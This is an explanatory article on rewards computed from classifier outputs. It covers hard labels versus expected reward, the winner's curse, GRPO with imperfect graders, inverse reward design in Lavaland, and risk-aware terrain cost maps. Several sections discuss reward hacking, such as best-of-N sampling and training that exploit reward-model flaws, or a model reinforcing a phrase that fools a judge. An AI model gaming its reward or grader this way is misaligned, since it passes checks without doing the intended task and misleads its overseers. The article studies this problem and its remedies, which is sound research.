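# Rewards built on upstream classifiers and the uncertainty they hide from the optimizer

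## How a classifier in front of a reward removes uncertainty

A reward function assigns a number to what a robot or an AI system does. An optimizer, such as a route planner or a learning algorithm, searches for behaviour that makes the number high. In textbook problems, the reward function uses the state of the world directly, such as whether the robot is at the goal. Few practical systems have access to that state. A delivery robot has a camera image, which a model must first classify as road or ditch. When a company trains a chatbot, a second language model must often check whether a written answer is right before the training program can reward it. An upstream classifier is any model that turns an input into a category or verdict on which a reward is then based.

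Most classifiers give a probability to every category (the soft output), but designers commonly keep only the most probable category (the hard label). The reward then depends only on the label, so a classification made with 51% confidence can produce the same reward as one that is nearly certain.

Passing the classifier's probabilities to the reward helps with failures where those probabilities were split between categories and a hard label hid the split. It does little when the classifier gave a high probability to the wrong category, because there was no doubt to hide.

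### The plug-in reward and the expected reward

The pipeline has three steps. An input x arrives. The classifier assigns a probability p(c|x) to each category c on its list. The reward function, which has a value r(c) for each category, then produces a number. With hard labels that number is the plug-in reward:

plug-in reward = r(argmax p(c|x))

This is the reward of the most probable category, taken as if it were certain. The alternative is to weight every category's reward by its probability:

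expected reward = Σ p(c|x) · r(c)

*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (Simeone, 2026) derives the second formula from first principles. To get the highest average payoff, an agent should work out the probability of each possible state given what it has observed, then choose the action with the highest expected payoff under those probabilities. If the probabilities are correct, the agent needs nothing else from the observation. Knowing only the most probable state is generally not enough.

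For example, a robot's planner might choose between two patches of ground using a cost map, a grid that assigns each cell a penalty for crossing it. The penalty is 1 for road, 5 for grass and 100 for a ditch.

| Cell | Classifier's output | Cost from the hard label | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% road, 45% ditch | 1 | 45.55 |
| B | 100% grass | 5 | 5 |

With the hard map, the robot crosses A, which on average costs nine times as much as B. The robot can make the same mistake when the probabilities are far from even. If q is the probability of a ditch, the expected cost of A is 1 + 99q, which exceeds B's cost of 5 once q is above about 4%. The hard map still assigns A a cost of 1 until q reaches 50%, so the robot takes the wrong cell whenever q is between those two values.

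How much harm this does depends on the penalties. If the penalty for a ditch were 6 instead of 100, crossing A would be the better choice at any ditch probability below 80%. A planner using the hard map would then be too cautious, avoiding A between 50% and 80% when it should cross.

An average may also be the wrong target. A risk-averse planner judges an action by its bad outcomes or by the spread of its outcomes. A cell with a 3% chance of ditch has an expected cost of 3.97 and beats grass on average, but a planner that requires 99% assurance must treat it as costing 100. Simeone shows that such a planner can use a set of categories instead of the full probabilities and plan for the worst member, provided the set is well chosen and contains the true category with the required probability. In this example, the set would have to consist of road and ditch. A hard label amounts to a set with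 one member and no guarantee about how likely it is to contain the true category.

### What search does to classifier errors

Hard labels can overstate a cell's penalty as well as understate it. A cell that is 55% likely to be ditch and 45% likely to be road gets a penalty of 100, although its expected penalty is 55.45. These errors would partly cancel if the robot crossed cells at random. But a planner looks for cells with low penalties, and the bad cells that the classifier has mistaken for good ones have penalties among the lowest on the map.

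Suppose a region holds 100 bad cells and the classifier has a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning it labels one bad cell in a hundred as good. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bad cell looks good is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With ten bad cells it would be about 10%, and with 500 it would be over 99%. The classifier is equally accurate in all three cases, but the search has more errors to find when there are more bad cells.

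Economists call the effect the winner's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that optimizing decisions against a learned model can systematically exploit the model's errors, even when the model is highly accurate, so the chosen policy looks better than it is. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates the placement of refugees in cities under conditions where no placement rule can beat random assignment. The standard method, which uses a predictive model to estimate how each refugee would have fared elsewhere, still reported employment gains of around 60%. A reward built on a classifier has the same structure, although the classifier labels inputs instead of predicting outcomes. In both cases, a learned model scores candidates and a search keeps the top scorers.

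The same thing happens with language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a learned reward can be accurate on average while optimization concentrates where its error is large. Their simplest case is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks the top-scoring one. Increasing N raises the chance of finding a good answer, but also the chance of finding an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model.

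The general name for this is reward hacking, which means gaining reward in ways that lower performance on the intended goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It compares a true reward with a proxy, the stand-in that the optimizer receives. The pair is hackable if some policy, or rule for choosing actions, scores strictly higher than another on the proxy but strictly lower on the true reward. The two columns of costs in the table above form a hackable pair, since A ranks above B under the hard map and below B under the expected cost.

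Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot. Cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen has true values of 1, 1.5 and 3, but the proxy assigns 1 to each. The proxy therefore ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1), although the kitchen is worth more (3 against 2.5). They also prove that if policies may randomize freely, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that rank all policies equally. This standard is demanding because a proxy counts as hackable if it misleads on any pair of policies, even if a given optimizer never comes across that pair.

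### Ambiguity, unfamiliarity and shared errors

"Uncertainty" here covers at least three things. One is ambiguity, where the input fits several known categories, as with the cell that is 55% road and 45% ditch. Soft outputs are designed to express ambiguity, and hard labels most plainly discard it.

Unfamiliarity is a different kind of uncertainty, which arises when the input is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. A classifier's probabilities usually add up to 100% over a fixed list of categories, so each one measures how likely a category is, assuming that one on the list is correct. A terrain classifier that knows only grass, road and ditch has no way to report "none of these". If a robot using it encounters lava, the classifier must still divide 100% among those three categories. An even split would at least be a warning, but the classifier may instead assign 98% to road.

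Optimization tends to produce unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues note that a language model trained against a learned reward may start writing answers that were rare or absent in the data used to learn that reward. Good accuracy on that data then guarantees little about accuracy on the new answers.

Finally, errors on similar inputs are correlated. If a classifier mistakes one shaded ditch for road, it will probably mistake the next one too. Separate probabilities for each cell don't capture this correlation. Suppose the classifier gives each of the ten cells on a route a 1% chance of being a ditch, and a single ditch ends the trip. With these same ten outputs, the trip fails about 9.6% of the time if the chances are independent, but 1% of the time if the cells are either all ditches or all road because they are the same kind of ground in the same light.

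Shared errors also change the search problem. If the classifier is either right about all 100 bad cells or wrong about all of them, the chance of at least one false positive drops from 63% to 1%, but in that 1% of cases the whole region looks safe. Taking more pictures does not help much. If the classifier labels ten photographs of the same puddle and the reflection causes the mistake, all ten labels may be wrong for the same reason.

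### What calibration promises

A soft output is useful only if it is calibrated. Simeone defines a predictor as calibrated if, among all the observations to which it assigns the same probabilities, each state occurs as often as predicted. If the terrain classifier is calibrated, 45% of the cells with the same output as A are ditches. Acting on the expected reward is then the best policy on average among all policies that use only the classifier's output.

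Calibration doesn't guarantee that a classifier can distinguish one cell from another. A classifier that ignores the image and always reports the overall share of ditches in the landscape is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the planner no information about any particular cell. Simeone uses the same kind of case to separate calibration from accuracy.

For an optimizer, the more serious limit of calibration is that it describes an average over a set of inputs. Suppose a language-model judge gives each answer in a large set a 90% probability of being correct, and 90% of them are correct. The judge is calibrated on the set as a whole, even if the 1% of answers containing a certain confident phrase are always wrong and about 91% of the rest are right. If training then reinforces the phrase because it earns high scores, until every answer contains it, the unchanged judge still gives each answer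 90%, but none of them are correct.

Bastani and colleagues reach the same conclusion for predictive models. They examined the usual defences of the standard method, such as that the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated, and found that no combination of them prevents the winner's curse. A bias that is small on the historical data can become large on the cases a new policy creates. A planner that only sorts a fixed set of cells by their calibrated probabilities cannot create new kinds of cell, so it is less exposed than a language model, which can write whatever earns the reward.

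### Blackwell's theorem and who it covers

A classical argument for keeping the probabilities comes from Blackwell (1951), *Comparison of Experiments*. Blackwell called one experiment, or source of evidence, more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker can achieve with the first whatever expected losses are achievable with the second. He proved that this holds whenever the result of the second experiment can be simulated by processing the result of the first, without observing anything more. Blackwell (1953), *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, took up the equivalence of the two conditions without restricting the number of outcomes.

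A classifier computes a hard label from its probabilities, and the label alone isn't enough to recover them. A decision-maker who uses information correctly therefore never does better with the label than with the probabilities, because they can always work out the label themselves. For cell A, they do better with the probabilities because they can see the 45%.

More information is guaranteed not to hurt a decision-maker who uses it correctly. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, stress that this guarantee requires choosing the best action afresh for every state of belief. Someone who follows a fixed rule can be worse off with better information. The paper proves that, for rules that act on the decision-maker's beliefs, more information never hurts exactly when the rule's expected loss is a concave function of those beliefs, meaning that splitting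 one belief into several sharper ones never raises the average loss.

The hard map's rule fails this test. Under this rule, the robot crosses A when road is the more probable label and otherwise takes the grass. With a 52% chance of ditch, it takes the grass at a cost of 5. Suppose a sensor then moves the estimate to 40% or 64%, each half the time. At 64% the robot still takes the grass, but at 40% it crosses, at an expected cost of 40.6. Adding the sensor therefore raises the average cost from 5 to 22.8. A planner that compared expected costs would take the grass in both cases, keeping the cost at 5.

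Fixed rules are one exception, and overreacting to evidence is another. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) shows that a person who overreacts can do worse with some information than with none, even when choosing between just two actions.

A system trained to maximize reward is even further from Blackwell's decision-maker. In the usual setup, a language model in training receives a reward rather than the judge's probabilities, and the training algorithm makes outputs that earned a high reward more likely without checking whether the verdict was true. Training also changes the inputs the judge will receive next, whereas Blackwell's theorem compares signals about a fixed world. The theorem does apply to the designer, who can round a probability later but cannot restore one that was discarded. It does not show that a reward made from probabilities will train a better model, and in some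 experiments coarser rewards have done better.

### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

To train a language model with reinforcement learning, one gives it a prompt, scores its answer, and adjusts its parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Whether a score is high or low depends on the score expected for that prompt. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model of similar size to estimate that expected score.

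*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another. Answer i, with reward r_i, receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer gets the same advantage. The full method also limits the size of each step and penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself.

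The rewards in *DeepSeekMath* came from a learned scoring model, but GRPO now often runs on pass-or-fail marks, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose one answer in a group of eight passes. The mean is 0.125 and the population standard deviation is about 0.331, so the passing answer gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, or about 2.65, and each failing answer gets about −0.38. The passing answer gets the same advantage whether the grader passed it at 51% or 99%. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) emphasizes that GRPO does not judge correctness and works only from the marks it receives. Using the grader's probabilities as rewards does not automatically solve this, because dividing by the standard deviation stretches small differences too.

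The formula also gives the largest advantages to the rarest passes. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists an advantage of 3.87 for a lone pass in a group of 16 and 7.94 for one in a group of 64. The size of the whole group's update, however, is proportional to the standard deviation of the marks, as Bay and Yearick show. That standard deviation is 0.33 for one pass in eight and 0.5 for an even split. When all the marks are the same, it is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Using recorded solve rates for about 216,000 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that this happens in 44% of groups of eight.

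If the model cannot solve a problem at all, a correct grader gives every answer a zero, and the model learns nothing from them. If the grader instead has a false-positive rate of 1%, with independent errors, a group of eight answers contains at least one false pass about 8% of the time. For a group of 64, the number that *DeepSeekMath* sampled for each question, the figure is about 47%. Only these groups change the model, and they make wrong answers more likely.

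## Lavaland: a terrain classifier with no class for lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target across lawns and dirt paths. She trains a perception system to recognize the terrain she expects, then uses its output in a reward that favours quick routes and avoids grass. After deployment, the robot encounters lava. The perception system gives a meaningless classification, so the reward computed from it is arbitrary, and the robot may drive into the lava.

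Alice never decided that lava was acceptable. She didn't think of it, so the failure comes from unfamiliarity rather than ambiguity.

### The experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this scenario in Lavaland, a simulated grid on which a robot moves in four directions. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

In the harder version of the experiment, the robot observes 50 numbers for each cell instead of its terrain type. The numbers are drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and spread depend on the terrain. Lava has its own distribution, so the numbers contain evidence of it, but the designer has no examples of lava to learn from.

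The designer intends a reward of +1 for target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The experiment compared two ways of writing this down:

- **Raw observations.** The designer takes 1,000 examples of the three known terrains and fits a linear regression from the 50 numbers straight to the reward.
- **Classifier features.** The designer trains a classifier to sort cells into dirt, grass or target, and attaches the three rewards to its output.

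The experiment measured the share of runs in which the robot's path touched lava. One robot took the written reward literally, while others used the paper's remedy, which infers what the designer meant and plans cautiously.

The remedy reduced contact with lava. With raw observations, results were close to those in simpler worlds where every terrain, including lava, had its own indicator. With classifier features, every method, including the remedy, did worse. The paper plots these results as bars without printed values, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gap.

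### Why the classifier made things worse

The authors explain the literal robot's behavior this way: the classifier labels each cell before the cell gets a reward, so there is a fair chance that it labels at least one lava cell as target. With just five lava cells, each equally likely to receive any of the three labels, the chance of at least one false target is about 87% if the labels are independent and 33% if all five cells get the same one. A single false target can be enough to lead the robot into lava, because the reward for a target is ten times the reward for dirt.

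The classifier also limits how low lava's reward can be. The lowest reward attached to any label is −0.2, for grass, so the robot can never treat lava as worse than grass. A linear fit also gives lava an arbitrary value, but that value can fall well below −0.2.

Soft outputs would not remove this limit. An average of +1, +0.1 and −0.2 always lies between −0.2 and +1. If the classifier were completely undecided about a lava cell and gave each label a third of the probability, the expected reward would be 0.3, three times the reward for certain dirt. The robot would then prefer cells that baffled its classifier. (The experiment did not compare hard labels with soft outputs.)

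The remedy performed worse for a different reason. It looks for rewards that are weighted sums of the 50 observations. When the written reward is such a sum, one of the candidates matches it exactly. A classifier's output is not a weighted sum, since it can jump from one label to another after a small change in the observations. Inference then requires both finding a linear reward that reproduces the robot's behaviour and estimating how uncertain that reward is. According to the paper, finding the reward is much easier with raw observations.

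### The written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about the reward she intended. Her reward worked on maps of grass and dirt, so it is good evidence of how she wants the robot to treat those terrains, but it provides hardly any evidence about lava.

The method assumes that the true reward of a path is w·φ, where φ adds up the features of the cells on the path and w holds a weight for each feature. It also assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, by the true reward, in the training world. Let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote, M̃ the training world, and φ̃ the average feature total that a robot following w̃ collects there. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior, the probability of each candidate w after taking her choice into account:

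P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the designer's reward, and β is her assumed skill at designing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written, using the behaviour each would have produced. Dividing by Z(w) stops a candidate w from looking likely merely because it gives every path a high score.

In the simple version, lava has its own feature. No path in the training world crosses lava, so the lava entry of φ is always zero, and the lava weight changes neither the exponential nor Z(w). If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior, so weights that penalize lava heavily remain as likely as they were before Alice wrote anything. In the 50-number version, similar reasoning applies to observation patterns that lava produces but the training terrain does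 not.

Computing Z(w) exactly is usually impossible, because it requires solving a planning problem for each alternative reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited set of alternative rewards. The other, based on inverse reinforcement learning (which infers rewards from demonstrated behaviour), treats the written reward as though Alice had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times.

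### Planning for the worst sampled reward

The posterior is of little use if the planner maximizes expected reward. Rewards are linear in the weights, so this is the same as planning with one reward function, the posterior mean. Suppose the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. Its mean is 0, which is better than grass at −0.2, so the robot would cross lava to avoid grass.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a set of weights w_1, w_2, … from the posterior and chose the path whose lowest score under any of them was highest:

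chosen path = argmax over paths ξ of [ min over i of w_i·φ(ξ) ]

In the example, lava now counts as −10 and the robot goes around it.

They also tried taking the minimum separately at each cell. This is more cautious, since a different sampled reward can supply the penalty at each step, and it was substantially more robust. They suspect this was because their sampling was approximate. With one minimum for the whole path, a single sample has to capture the worst case for every terrain. With a minimum per cell, each terrain needs a penalty from only one of the samples.

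The procedure also helped when two sensors disagreed. In this version of Lavaland, both sensors identified the terrain correctly during training, but at test time one classified lava as target and the other classified it as grass. A reward based on either sensor would have produced the same behaviour in training, so both rewards remained likely. The cautious robot went to a target on which the sensors agreed.

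Worst-case planning has a complication that average-case planning lacks, which is that it needs a reference point. Suppose action A earns 5 under one sampled reward and 1 under another, while action B earns 2 under both. One can measure these rewards as they stand, or relative to what A or B would earn:

| Rewards measured from | A | B | Worst case for A | Worst case for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
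| Zero | 5 or 1 | 2 or 2 | 1 | 2 | B |
| Action A | 0 or 0 | −3 or +1 | 0 | −3 | A |
| Action B | +3 or −1 | 0 or 0 | −1 | 0 | B |

Under each sampled reward, the gap between A and B is the same in every row, and A's average lead is always 1. Only the worst-case choice changes, and it is whichever action serves as the reference. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so a designer could unintentionally change the robot's behaviour by recoding the features.

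The paper considers three reference points. Setting the starting state's reward to zero makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very uncertain. Using the feature totals from training makes it fall back on paths like those Alice saw. The third option compares each path with all the other available paths. The training totals worked best in an internal comparison, which the paper attributes to the similarity between the training and test maps. It says the right choice probably depends on the situation.

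### What caution costs and what it assumes

A robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest using the posterior to decide when to ask the designer. A milder approach is to mix the two ways of planning. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) maximizes

λ · (average performance) + (1 − λ) · (average over the worst outcomes)

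where both averages run over the possible rewards and the user sets λ between 0 and 1. It reports better overall performance than pure worst-case or pure average planning, though in learning from demonstrations. It leaves the application to inverse reward design for future work. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) adapts the same objective to continuous problems in which the effects of actions are not known in advance.

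A deeper assumption is that the true reward, or something close to it, is among the candidates. "Inverse Reward Design" warns that this would probably fail in Lavaland if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values. Suppose grass is pure green, lava is pure red, and the target is yellow, the sum of the two. If grass is worth −0.2 and the target +1, the weight on green must be −0.2 and the weight on red +1.2. Every candidate that fits the known terrain then rates lava above the target, so planning for the worst of them does not help.

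*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) reports this kind of failure in simulation. When the true reward was quadratic but the inference assumed it was linear, the posterior, which was meant to express uncertainty about the reward, became narrow even though performance in new environments stayed poor.

The main experiment also leaves a gap in the argument for the remedy, because it compared the full method only with a robot that took the reward literally. A classifier able to reject unfamiliar inputs might have avoided lava without inferring Alice's intentions, but the experiment did not include one.

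### Asking the designer

Mindermann and colleagues replaced the single written reward with a series of questions in which the designer picks the best of a few candidate rewards, and each answer updates the posterior. A question can require the designer to compare two mediocre options, such as an expensive daytime flight and a cheap overnight one. A reward written only to find the best flight would never reveal which of these the designer prefers. In simulations, this method led to better choices in new environments than the original did. But all the questions concerned one training environment, and Mindermann and colleagues note that they still could not infer the weight of a feature absent from it, such as lava.

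*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extended the questions to environments the robot meets after deployment. The robot collects these environments into batches. For each batch, the method chooses the question expected to give the most information, and the designer answers it separately for every environment in the batch. The updated posterior carries over to the next batch. Meanwhile, the robot plans cautiously, either by assuming the worst sampled reward or by subtracting the variance of the sampled rewards from their average.

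On 12×12 grids, the single-environment method came close to the best performance after about 50 questions but never identified the true reward exactly. The batch method identified it after 10 to 30 updates, depending on batch size. Each update required one answer, so the designer also had less to do. When each of six batches introduced new features, the method needed about 40 updates. While the posterior was still wide, the cautious planner's paths had roughly half the reward variance of paths from a planner that used the average.

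Subtracting the variance worked better than planning for the worst case, but here too caution kept the robot on safe routes with much lower rewards until the posterior had narrowed. Liampas calls the extreme form of this caution "blindness to success", where a robot ignores its goal and stays in states it can be sure of.

These results come from easier conditions than those in which the classifier caused harm. A program that knew the true reward answered the queries, and each new kind of terrain had features that the planner could read directly. If a classifier had already labelled the lava as grass, the method would have had no new feature to query.

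### Larger problems

There are a few larger tests, most of which examine one part of the idea. *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) kept the worst-case planning but inferred the possible rewards from an expert's behaviour. The expert acted on a 10×10 grid with only some of the terrain types, and the resulting policy ran on a 50×50 grid with all five. The policy avoided the terrain that the expert had never encountered.

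Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, tested the inference with people. Thirty participants designed rewards for a grid world, and 60 did so for a simulated seven-joint robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Writing a separate reward for each environment and combining them by inference took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments. It also cut regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible plan, by 69.8% in new environments. However, Ratner and colleagues planned with the posterior mean, which they say disregards the uncertainty, so the study did not test whether caution keeps a robot out of lava.

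He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, used the posterior to find situations that the designer had overlooked. Fourteen robotics experts wrote rewards for a simulated car merging into another lane. After each attempt, the program proposed the traffic situation expected to reveal most about the intended reward. The resulting rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than rewards written when the program proposed random or difficult-looking situations. Each round takes a lot of computation, because the program must plan for every pairing of a sampled reward with a candidate situation. The method works best when the situations available during development include those the car will later meet, so a designer can discover lava this way only if the simulator can generate it. Neither the arm nor the car had a learned classifier between its sensors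 and its reward.

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, question whether there is always one true reward to infer. In their example, a supervisor wants a robot to reach a safe state by pressing one of two switches, but mixes up which switch leads there. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor therefore sends the robot to the unsafe state. They argue that a robot should infer which outcomes the person expects and ask about them. On grids of up to 12×12, their version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 of the user's expectations on average. That version did not compute the posterior, so the results are weak evidence against the original method. The switch example is a stronger objection, because the supervisor is mistaken about how the world works, and a posterior over reward weights cannot represent that mistake.

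## Cost maps in off-road robots and self-driving cars

Many off-road robots, like the robot in Lavaland, classify the terrain and then assign a cost based on the class. To build a semantic cost map, engineers train a segmentation network to assign a terrain class to every pixel of a camera image. The software uses depth readings from a stereo camera or lidar (a laser scanner) to place the pixels on a grid of the ground. It then gives each cell its most likely class and looks up the cost that the engineers set by hand for that class. A planner finds the route with the lowest total cost.

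Choosing the most likely class discards the classifier's confidence, and the lookup table discards all variation within a class. Cai, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Aware Off-Road Navigation via a Learned Speed Distribution Map*, note that two off-road datasets have 20 and 24 classes but divide vegetation only into "bush", "grass" and "tree". A robot can drive through some bushes, while others slow it down or stop it. Even when the classifier is certain and correct that a cell contains a bush, the planner can't determine which kind it is from the label. Some datasets have finer labels, such as "traversable grass", but these apply only to the vehicle that the labellers had in mind.

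One formula covers both losses:

p(cost | image) = Σ p(c | image) · p(cost | c)

The first factor is the classifier's probability for class c, and the second is the spread of costs within that class. A semantic cost map treats the most probable class as certain and assigns each class a single cost. The expected-cost calculation uses the classifier's probabilities but still assigns each class a single cost.

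*Learning-based Traversability Costmap for Autonomous Off-road Navigation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces the hand-set table with a trained network that uses terrain classes, the shape of the ground and the robot's speed to predict how much the ground will shake the robot. In simulation, the robot reached its goal in 100% of runs on a hillside and 97% in a forest, compared with 47% and 40% when it used a map with preset scores for terrain classes and geometry. The two maps differed in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much either loss contributed to the gap.

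### Conditional value at risk

Once the planner has a distribution of costs for each cell, it needs a rule for turning the distribution into one number. The average is one option. Many robotics papers prefer conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Fan, Otsu and colleagues (2021), in *STEP*, define it for a cost R and a level α between 0 and 1 as

CVaR_α(R) = min over z of [ z + E[max(R − z, 0)] / (1 − α) ]

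The minimum occurs when z is the value at risk (VaR), the cost at which the worst (1 − α) share of outcomes begins.

The earlier cell has a 3% chance of being ditch (cost 100) and is otherwise road (cost 1), so on average it beats grass (cost 5). With α = 0.95, CVaR is the average cost of the worst 5% of outcomes, which here are the 3% that are ditch and another 2% that are road. That gives (3 × 100 + 2 × 1) / 5 = 60.4, so the planner chooses the grass. VaR at the same level is only 1, because the ditch makes up less than 5% of the outcomes. CVaR also depends on how bad the tail is. If the ditch cost 1,000, CVaR would rise to 600.4 but VaR would still be 1.

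(Some papers reverse the meaning of α and use a low value for a cautious planner, so the share of outcomes averaged is a safer guide than the symbol.)

STEP applies CVaR to hazards such as collisions, steps, tipping over and slipping. It treats each hazard as an independent, normally distributed cost and takes a weighted average, which gives a formula fast enough for a moving robot:

CVaR_α = μ + σ · φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / (1 − α)

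μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the combined cost, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. At α = 0.95, the formula adds about 2.06 standard deviations to the mean. The normal assumption fits poorly when the ground is either fine or disastrous. For the cell above, the standard deviation is 16.9 and the formula gives 38.8, well below the true value of 60.4.

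Fan and colleagues compared risk levels in 50 simulations on random maps. Planners that used close to the average cost took shorter paths, while more cautious ones made long detours over safer ground. The team also ran STEP on a wheeled robot in an abandoned subway and on a four-legged robot in a lava tube, where it covered 420 metres in 24 minutes. They did not measure a baseline in those runs, but they report that their earlier system, which ignored uncertainty, often switched between plans as sensor noise made obstacles appear and disappear.

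### One classifier, with and without its probabilities

A simulated planetary rover provides the most direct test of what a planner loses when it uses a hard label. In *Risk-aware Path Planning via Probabilistic Fusion of Traversability Prediction for Planetary Rovers*, Endo, Taniai and colleagues (2023) planned routes over loose ground on which wheels slip. On a climb, slip is the fraction of the commanded speed that the rover fails to reach, so 0 means it moves at the commanded speed and 1 means it is stuck.

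Endo and colleagues used a segmentation network to estimate the probability of each terrain class. For each class, a separate model predicted a distribution of slip from the steepness of the ground. One planner used only the slip model of the most likely class. Another mixed the models of all the classes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. The researchers tested each planner with the average slip, with value at risk (VaR) and with conditional value at risk (CVaR) over the worst 1% of outcomes, using 300 maps, 100 of each of three kinds.

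On the standard maps, colour identified the terrain. A second kind of map had noisier slip measurements. On the ambiguous maps, each of four colours stood for two of the eight terrain classes, so the rover could not tell from the image alone which of the two it faced. The table gives the share of maps on which the rover reached its goal without getting stuck or losing control.

| Maps | Top class, average slip | All classes, average slip | Top class, CVaR | All classes, CVaR |
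|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71% | 75% | 75% | 96% |
| Noisy slip | 60% | 71% | 62% | 77% |
| Ambiguous colour | 11% | 38% | 2% | 95% |

On the ambiguous maps, keeping the class probabilities raised the success rate from 11% to 38%, and adding CVaR raised it to 95%. CVaR did not help on those maps when the planner kept only the top class, because the planner then guarded against bad outcomes on the predicted terrain, which was often wrong, and did not account for those on the actual terrain.

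The average did poorly partly because the planner averaged the slip before converting it to travel time, which is proportional to 1 / (1 − slip). Averaging this early discards information about the risk of getting stuck. If a cell has an even chance of slip 0 and slip 1, the average is 0.5, and the planner estimates that the crossing will take twice as long as it would without slip, even though the rover gets stuck half the time.

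Much of the terrain in these maps is ambiguous, but all of it is on the classifier's list, so the result is little evidence about unlisted terrain such as lava. A follow-up paper, *Deep Probabilistic Traversability with Test-time Adaptation for Uncertainty-aware Planetary Rover Navigation* (Endo, Taniai and Ishigami, 2024), predicts slip distributions directly from a rover's past drives and adapts the model during deployment. It reports more robust routes in new conditions, again in simulation.

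### Predicting speed and traction

Cai and colleagues' speed map accounts for variation within a terrain class. A small network uses the terrain class and commanded speed to predict the probability that the robot's actual speed falls in each of ten ranges between 0 and 5 metres per second. The training data came from three minutes of driving a simulated robot with a joystick. About a quarter of the bushes were impassable, but the classifier labelled both bushes and grass as "vegetation". The predicted speed distribution for vegetation therefore had two peaks, one near zero and one near the commanded speed.

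The planner gives each cell a risk-adjusted speed:

speed = β · (average of the slowest 10% of outcomes) + (1 − β) · (average of all outcomes)

Suppose a robot told to drive at 4 metres per second does so in 75% of vegetation cells and stops in the rest. Its average speed in vegetation is 3 metres per second, and its average in the slowest 10% of cells is 0. With β = 0, the planner treats vegetation as only slightly slower than dirt, where the robot always reaches 4. With β = 0.6, the adjusted speed in vegetation is 1.2, so the planner will accept a detour over dirt up to 3.3 times as long as the route through vegetation.

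In a detailed simulation, raising β from 0 to 0.6 increased the success rate from 42% to 72% but moderately reduced speed. The simulator supplied the terrain types for the training data, so the gain came mainly from handling variation within each type. Using the segmentation network's own probabilities was left for future work.

Another paper by the same group replaced speed with traction, the ratio of achieved to commanded velocity. Cai, Everett and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Traversability Model for Risk-Aware Motion Planning in Off-Road Environments*, predicted separate distributions for driving forward and for turning, from terrain classes and ground height. They tried two ways of planning with these distributions:

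- **Worst outcomes.** The planner draws 1,024 possible traction maps, simulates each candidate movement on all of them, and averages the worst results.
- **Worst traction.** The planner averages the lowest traction values in each cell and simulates each movement once on the resulting map.

Simulating once takes much less computation, but it assumes low traction is always bad. That is usually true for a robot trying to reach a goal quickly, though it may not be for other tasks.

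### Flagging unfamiliar ground

A predicted distribution can be just as wrong as a predicted class if the ground is unlike anything in the training data. The traction paper therefore takes the network's internal features for each patch of ground and estimates how common similar features were during training. The planner avoids patches that score below a threshold. In simulations built from data on two real forests, one for training and one for testing, this raised the success rate by up to 30%. Stricter thresholds also made trips longer, because the robot had to go around more ground.

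Cai, Ancha and colleagues (2023), in *EVORA*, built the check into the network itself with a method called evidential deep learning. The network outputs a traction distribution p and an amount of evidence n, which grows with the number of similar patches in the training data. The final prediction is a weighted average of p and a prior that treats every traction value as equally likely:

prediction = (n₀ · prior + n · p) / (n₀ + n)

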